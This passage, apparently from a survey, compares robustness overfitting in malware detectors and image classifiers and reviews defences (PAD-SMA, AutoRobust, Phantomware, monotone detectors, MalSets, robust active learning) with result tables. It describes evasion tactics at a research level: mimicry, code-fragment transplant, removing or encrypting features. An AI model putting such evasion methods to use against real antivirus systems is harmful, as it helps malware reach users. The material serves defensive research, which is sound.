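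Larger attack budgets contain smaller ones. A limit of 12/255 allows every pixel shift of up to 8/255, and a file that may grow by 5% may also grow by 1%. Dai and colleagues call an attacker unforeseen only in cases like these, where $T$ contains all of $S$ and more. By this definition, an attacker who gains new code fragments is unforeseen, but one who drops appending and uses only displacement is not, because neither set contains the other. Published tests of "unseen" malware attacks include both kinds of attacker.

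Dai and colleagues also define a measure, variation, that can express the difference between more of the same change and a new kind of change. Variation is the largest difference in a classifier's internal output between two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs. They prove that low variation under the attacker's set $T$ keeps the first gap, $L_T-L_S$, small. The defender can measure variation only under $S$, so the result helps in training only if low variation under $S$ guarantees low variation under $T$.

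For a linear score with weights $w_i$ and shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ in every input, the variation is

$$V=2\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

Doubling the limit doubles $V$, so lowering $V$ for small shifts also lowers it for large ones. But suppose training changes only the features in group A, as with the toy detector described earlier. The variation in training is then $2\varepsilon\sum_{i\in A}|w_i|$, which can be zero while the weights in group B remain large. The defender would then learn nothing about an attack on B from measuring this variation. New code fragments create this problem when they add features that training never changed. Dai and colleagues caution that their bounds can be loose and that the guarantee may not extend to neural networks.

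**Discrete inputs.** Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. A byte takes one of 256 values with no natural order, and MalConv reads about two million bytes. In the appending attack, a gradient step generally lands between possible bytes, and the attacker has to round it to the nearest real one. Lucas and colleagues point out that changing one byte can also alter the gradient for the others, so the attack repeats the process. These difficulties make incomplete searches more likely, both in training and in testing.

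Malware attackers have fewer options at each step than image attackers because they must turn altered features back into a working program. But they may be able to change the input much more overall. Noise added to an image is limited so that people can still recognise the picture, whereas a program's label depends on what it does, so an attacker can change a great deal of it without making it any less malicious.

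An attacker may want to disguise an image of any class as another, so the defender has to protect every class. Malware attacks are one-sided, because malware authors only need malicious files to look benign. This allows defences like MalSets, which have no obvious counterpart in general image classification. It also allows shortcuts, such as flagging more files of every kind.

Tramèr and Boneh tested attackers who split one perturbation budget between two kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, mixing two kinds of noise lowered robust accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, and mixing dense noise with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On handwritten digits, mixing dense noise with rotations and shifts lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. Malware authors can often use several families of changes in full without sharing a budget, so the danger to malware detectors might be greater.

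When two attackers can make the same changes, the one who knows more about the classifier should do at least as well, because that attacker could always copy the other's method. The handwritten-digit classifier was an exception in practice only because the gradient-based searches were poor. But as Bostani and colleagues argue for malware, knowing more about the classifier doesn't let an attacker make new kinds of changes. The same holds for images, where an attacker who can warp pictures may beat a better-informed one who can only add noise.

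### One failure or two?

Malware detectors and image classifiers arguably overfit in the same way. Both are trained with the same objective, which doesn't require a classifier to resist anything outside $S$. Image classifiers can also lose nearly all their robustness when the attacker gains new options, as in the drop from 47.5% to 2.5%. In both fields, training against one attack often protects against another but not the reverse, and stronger training on one attack can leave a classifier more vulnerable to others.

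The opposing argument, that malware attackers have an ever-growing set of modifications while image attackers have a fixed set that a defender can train against, holds only when image attackers are limited to small pixel shifts. Kang and colleagues include any attack that the defender doesn't know about and that leaves the image's true label unchanged, a set as open-ended as the malware modifications that preserve functionality. The difference between changes with a fixed numerical limit and structured changes that attackers can keep inventing therefore matters more than the difference between images and malware, since both kinds of change occur in both fields.

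The evidence therefore suggests that malware detectors and image classifiers overfit in basically the same way. Three features of the malware problem affect how severe the overfitting is and which defences are available: modified programs must still work, attackers only try to make malware look benign, and there is no standard measure of distance between programs. Their effect is hard to estimate because the image and malware studies differ in their data, models, budgets and attacks all at once.

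Li and colleagues' image-based malware detector offers a partial comparison. Much like an ordinary image classifier, it lost most of its robustness to dense pixel noise when the noise budget grew, and that robustness didn't carry over to rerouted function calls. This suggests the type of change matters more than whether the input began as a photograph or a program. But the evidence comes from one detector, and the study included no matching test on photographs.

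Matched experiments on images and malware could help answer this question. Researchers could give an image attacker a fixed stock of small patches to paste into pictures, train a classifier on half of them, and then let the attacker use the rest, as McFadden and colleagues did with code fragments. If both fields used the same type of network, number of examples and search, a similar collapse in robustness on images would make the open-ended stock the likely cause. If robustness held up much better on images, the explanation would have to involve something specific to programs or their features.

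A separate experiment could look for robust overfitting in malware detectors by training one for a hundred passes or more and running the same attack on unseen files after each pass. Feature-based detectors would be a practical place to start because their training examples take little time to generate.

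## Which methods widen the robustness, and at what cost?

Training on several attacks at once, or on varied attacks found by a learned search, protected detectors more broadly in the experiments described so far, but attackers using new modifications still often evaded them. Researchers have tried changing what the detector trains on, building a robustness guarantee into its design, and repeating the hardening as malware changes. All these methods leave some attacks uncovered, and most make the detector worse at telling unmodified malware from benign software.

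### Training on more than an attacker can do

*PAD* lets the training attack change an Android app's features in ways that might break the app. As in Li and Li's argument for training on the largest possible set of changes, a detector that resisted the worst of these would also resist the changes that are possible in real apps. But an ordinary search over thousands of features rarely finds the worst case.

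To make the search easier, PAD adds a second network, the adversary detector. It gives an app with features $x$ a score $\psi(x)$, which rises as the features become less like those of ordinary apps. It trains on ordinary apps and on copies of them with at least half of the features, chosen at random, set to their maximum value. The network's structure makes $\psi$ convex.

During hardening, the attack has to fool both networks. It looks for the features $x'$ that maximize

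$$L\big(f_\theta(x'),\text{malicious}\big)-\lambda\,\psi(x')$$

$\lambda$ sets the penalty for looking unusual. If the loss $L$ is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough, subtracting this bowl-shaped penalty from $L$ leaves a surface with a single peak. A search that keeps climbing will then approach the strongest attack instead of stopping at a weaker one.

PAD proves that after $T$ steps on $d$ features, the attack achieves at least a fraction $1-\exp(-cT/d)$ of the possible gain, where $c$ depends on the curvature and can't exceed 1. This guarantee is weak for a detector with 10,000 features, since 100 steps guarantee only about 1% of the possible gain even if $c=1$. The proof also treats features as continuous, while an app either has a feature or doesn't.

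In use, the system accepts the malware detector's verdict if $\psi(x)$ is below a threshold. If $\psi(x)$ is above the threshold and the detector classifies the app as benign, the system returns "not sure" and leaves the app for further analysis.

The full defence, PAD-SMA, trains on a mixture of three versions of PGD. *PAD* tests it on two collections of Android apps, with 13 attacks that ignore the adversary detector and 18 that take it into account. The table compares its robust accuracy under four of the 18 with that of a network trained on the "max" attack of Li and Li. The mimicry attack copies features from benign apps and needs no gradients.

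| Attack | PAD-SMA, Drebin apps | PAD-SMA, Malscan apps | "Max" training, Drebin apps | "Max" training, Malscan apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature at a time | 93.0% | 89.3% | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| Iterative "max" | 88.7% | 83.5% | 69.6% | 47.1% |
| Mimicry, 1 benign app | 94.2% | 83.7% | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| Mimicry, 30 benign apps | 74.3% | 53.7% | 70.6% | 52.5% |

PAD-SMA's advantage was largest against the iterative attack, which follows gradients, and small against mimicry. With 30 benign apps to copy from, mimicry evaded PAD-SMA on Malscan almost as often as it evaded the simpler defence. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's search attack for binary features later defeated PAD-SMA almost completely. PAD-SMA therefore improved robustness mainly against attacks similar to those it trained on.

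Accuracy on unmodified apps fell by no more than 2.16 points, but the malware detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.45% to 2.36% on Drebin and from 2.73% to 8.58% on Malscan, not counting benign apps labeled "not sure". The detector also missed less unmodified malware, so some of the robustness may come from flagging more apps of every kind. Giving the adversarial examples more weight in training raised robust accuracy against the strongest mimicry attack on Drebin from 74.3% to 85.3%, but reduced the F1 score from around 90% to 78%.

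### Training only on what an attacker can do

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) recommends listing every modification that a realistic attacker could make, then training on all of them and no others. Gaining robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another, so training on changes that no attacker can make might weaken a detector against real ones.

Its method, AutoRobust, hardened a component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a program did during 150 seconds in an isolated environment, such as which files it opened and which system functions it used. An agent that learns by trial and error edits the reports:

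1. At each step, the agent chooses a kind of edit, one of the report's 13 sections and the text to insert. It can add entries to any section and replace entries in all but the one for system functions, where a replacement might break the malware. It can't remove entries.
2. The agent stops when the detector classifies the report as benign or when it reaches the limit on edits.
3. The edited reports join the training data with the label "malicious", and the detector trains on them together with the original reports.
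4. The cycle repeats 15 times.

Running every modified program would have taken about seven years on the team's equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. To check that real programs could produce the edited reports, the researchers made the corresponding changes to a few running programs and confirmed that the malware still worked.

The researchers then trained a new agent from scratch against the finished detector. For comparison, they hardened another copy with changes that followed the detector's gradients, whether or not a program could produce them.

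| Training | Attack succeeds with up to 1,000 edits | Attack succeeds with up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unmodified reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The average report has about 1,000 entries, so the attacker could make extensive changes. AutoRobust did not measurably reduce ordinary accuracy, but the task was easy. The malware came from only three families, and the original detector already classified 99% of the reports correctly. AutoRobust might reduce accuracy on more varied malware.

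The new agent also had the same list of edits as the agent used in training, so the test covers a new search but no new edits. The paper includes a theorem that a detector resists evasion with probability $p$ exactly when the best possible attacker succeeds with probability $1-p$. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and the measured 0% is still not a guarantee, because the agent may not have found the best attack.

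After hardening, the detector's verdict depended less on the file names in the report and more on the system functions, which makes sense because the agent could not replace them. The threat model excludes attackers who have the malware's source code, but they could rewrite the program to use different functions, so the hardened detector may depend more heavily on entries they can change.

There is better evidence for including all feasible modifications in training than for excluding infeasible ones. When McFadden and colleagues withheld half of the code fragments from training, the detectors had almost no protection against that half. Excluding infeasible modifications is harder to justify as a general rule, because training on JSMA's unrealistic examples protected Bostani and colleagues' Android network against two realistic attacks.

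### Training on invented malware

Rullo designed Phantomware for new malware campaigns, when defenders have only a few samples to learn from. An attack might then produce too few evasive variants for adversarial training. If $V(m)$ is the set of working variants of malware $m$, and $D$ is the detector, the evasive variants are

$$E(m,D)=\{m'\in V(m): D(m')=\text{benign}\}$$

This set can be empty. Even if it isn't, no fixed number of search steps guarantees finding a member for every detector and every piece of malware. Attacks may still produce enough examples in most cases. REPLICANT, for instance, kept finding new ones through 15 rounds of hardening when it had enough training time.

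Phantomware doesn't modify any programs. A neural detector converts each file into a list of internal numbers before its final layer gives a verdict, and Phantomware invents such lists directly:

1. It selects benign files whose internal numbers are close to those of the new malware, along with others at the outer edges of the benign collection. Rullo used 1,000 of each.
2. For each internal number, it subtracts the average for the selected benign files from the average for the malware. It gives more weight to numbers that separate the two groups clearly. The result is a direction, $\Delta$, that leads from benign files towards the malware.
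3. It moves a benign file's numbers $g$ in that direction to get an invented malware sample, $\tilde m=g+\alpha\Delta$, with $\alpha$ drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.
4. It labels the invented samples "malicious" and retrains the final layer on them and on real files.

Suppose there are only two internal numbers, with $g=(2,5)$, $\Delta=(4,0)$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The invented sample is then $(4,5)$, which matches the benign file in the second number but has moved towards the malware in the first. The method always produces training data because it needs only one malware sample to calculate a direction.

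Rullo first measured how well MalConv detects new campaigns without invented training samples. For each of 57 malware families, he trained it on five samples from that family and about 44,500 from the others, then tested it on the family's ten newest samples. MalConv detected all ten for 34 families but missed 10.5% of the new samples across all 57. Rullo then retrained it for the other 23 families, using 50 invented samples for each. He reports that Phantomware improves detection of unseen variants and robustness to adversarially modified malware.

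Phantomware changes only the final layer, so it can't help if a modification gives malware the same internal representation as a benign file, because the final layer would have to give both the same verdict. It also risks false alarms, because it labels points close to real benign files "malicious" and gives them extra weight. Training on real benign files at the same time should limit this, but may not prevent it.

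### Detectors whose score cannot fall

A monotone detector rules out some kinds of evasion by design. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give a general definition. Write $P\preceq P'$ if an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ with the permitted modifications. The guarantee needs two conditions: no permitted modification may lower any feature, and raising a feature may never lower the detector's score $f$. Then

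$$P\preceq P'\;\Rightarrow\;\phi(P)\le\phi(P')\;\Rightarrow\;f(\phi(P))\le f(\phi(P'))$$

If the original program scored above the threshold, so does the modified one. This proof holds for any search and any budget. It also holds for new families of modifications and combinations of families, provided that every modification in them only raises features.

Removing content breaks the first step of the proof. Suppose a detector adds 2 points for a suspicious system call and 2 for a suspicious network address, and flags any file that scores at least 3. A file with both scores at least 4, whatever an attacker adds to it. But if the attacker encrypts the address so the detector can't read it, the score drops to 2 and the file is no longer flagged. Rewriting has the same effect, because replacing a function with an equivalent one lowers the count of the original. *PAD* points out that detectors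 of this kind can stop attacks that add features or attacks that remove them, but not attacks that do both.

Even adding content to a file can help malware evade a detector that uses proportions as features. If a certain letter makes up half of a file's readable text, adding an equal amount of text without that letter cuts the letter's share to a quarter. EMBER, a common set of features for Windows files, includes proportions like this. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions.

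They compared the two feature sets on malware from families absent from the training data. They measured robustness by running eight attacks on 200 malware samples, and counted a detector as robust on a sample only if all eight failed. They measured ordinary detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, which is 50% for random guessing.

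| Detector | 40 chosen features: AUC | 40 chosen features: samples resisting | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: samples resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

With EMBER features, the monotone detectors were less robust than the ordinary ones because the attacks could lower some of those features. With the 40 chosen features, the monotone detectors resisted all eight attacks, but their AUC was 16 to 21 points lower. With the same 40 features, the ordinary neural network also resisted all eight. The monotone network's advantage is that it would also resist untested attacks that can't lower any of these features.

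Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be written as a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. With the right features, then, a monotone detector can in principle perform as well as any robust detector. However, the transformed feature could be the robust detector's own classification, so the theorem is little help in finding useful features.

### Learning which features an attacker can lower

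Choosing features by hand requires expert knowledge, so Gimenez and colleagues also tried learning which to use from 1,033 examples of modified malware. Their simpler method discards every feature whose value decreased in any of the examples. An ordinary random forest using the remaining EMBER features resisted all the attacks, and its AUC dropped only from 96.2% to 95.2%. Monotone gradient-boosted trees also resisted all the attacks, but their AUC was only 86.7%.

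Discarding features can waste useful information, because an attack can change two features without changing their sum. For example, replacing one function with an equivalent lowers the first function's count by one and raises the other's by one. In the second method, ERDALT, the first layer learns weighted sums of features, chosen so that the sums don't fall when the example attacks modify a file. A monotone network then turns these sums into a score.

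ERDALT had an AUC of 93.0%, and the attacks failed on 96% of samples. Adversarial training on the same examples gave similar robustness, about 95%, and a higher AUC of 97.6% with either random forests or ordinary gradient-boosted trees. ERDALT therefore had no clear advantage. Combining ERDALT with adversarial training stopped every attack but lowered the AUC to 85.5%.

ERDALT's robustness proof holds only if the defender knows every feature change that a permitted modification can cause. A new modification may cause changes that were absent from the examples, so ERDALT shares the main weakness of adversarial training. The experiments used attacks from only one software package, so they did not test how well the learned features resist attacks from other tools.

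### Reducing the cost of monotone detection

Monotone detectors perform worse on unmodified files because no feature can lower a file's score. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues report that this affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features. Fixed lists also go out of date. In the study's Android data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period did not appear in the training year.

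Their detector, MalSets, has no fixed list. A text encoder turns the name of any feature, old or new, into numbers. A network then processes each feature separately and gives it several internal values. For each of these values, MalSets keeps only the highest one found in the app. If $h_j(s)$ is the $j$th value for feature $s$, the score of an app with features $S$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(S)=b+\sum_j w_j\max_{s\in S}h_j(s),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

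Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, and no weight is negative, so the score can't fall. An ordinary network sums the contributions instead, so benign features can cancel out malicious ones. For instance, four benign features worth −1 each would outweigh a malicious feature worth 3, while the maximum would stay at 3. With the open list of features, the overlap with benign apps affected only 3% of malware.

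The next table compares monotone detectors with ordinary versions of the same or a similar design. Herzog and colleagues tested them over 30 months, updating each monthly with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacker could transplant up to 100 code fragments into each app.

| Type of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Strongest attack's success against the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
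| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

MalSets lost about a fifth of its F1 score, compared with almost two thirds for the neural network. Applying the constraint only to the neural network's output layer was a poor compromise, because it lowered the F1 score by 20 points and the strongest attack still succeeded every time.

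MalSets had a higher F1 score than the ordinary version of its design when attackers were active. In another experiment, an attacker modified all the malware each month, and the modified apps could enter the monthly updates. The ordinary version learned from them, which reduced the attack's success to 24.5%, but its F1 score fell to 36.7%. The score fell further, to 30.3%, when the attacker also kept modifying each app until the detector labeled it benign with enough confidence that analysts would be unlikely to check it. MalSets stayed at 38.4% in both cases, about 2 and 8 points higher than the ordinary version, whereas its guarantee had lowered F1 by almost 10 points when there were no attacks.

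The guarantee covers neither attacks that hide or remove features nor data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. For example, an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps that are later used in training updates.

Randomized smoothing, another kind of certificate, bases the verdict on many randomly altered copies of a file. It covers edits to the file's raw bytes, but Herzog and colleagues note that it holds only for edits up to a limited size. Malware authors can often make much larger changes.

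### Keeping the protection up to date

Detectors need regular updates as malware changes, and these updates can undo hardening. In active learning, analysts label the new apps that the detector is least certain about, and the detector trains on them. McFadden and colleagues used this method to update seven types of Android detector with 400 apps a month. They compared ordinary updates with robust active learning, which also runs one round of the REPLICANT attack on each month's malware and adds the evasive samples to the update.

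The table shows averages over three years. One attacker had full access to the detector, and the other saw only its verdicts. Both kept using strategies they had learned at the start.

| Treatment | F1 score | Full-access attack succeeds | Verdict-only attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening or updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary updates only | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening only | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
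| Hardening, then ordinary updates | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Robust active learning | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates greatly improved the hardened detectors' F1 score but raised the full-access attack's success from 0.1% to 19.4%. The updates contained no adversarial samples, so they didn't train the detectors to stay robust. Adding adversarial samples to the updates kept the attack's success at 0.6%, with an F1 score less than a point below that of unhardened detectors given ordinary updates. This method also requires the defender to train an attack every month.

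An adaptive attacker could probably exceed the 0.6%, since attackers who learned a new strategy did much better than fixed ones in the earlier hardening experiments. A stronger test of robust active learning would let the attacker retrain after each update.

Robust active learning might also help against new code fragments, because the defender could add newly discovered ones to each month's training attack. The three-year experiment doesn't test this, since the attackers' set of fragments never changed. Even with monthly updates, attackers could exploit a new fragment until the defender found it and trained on it.
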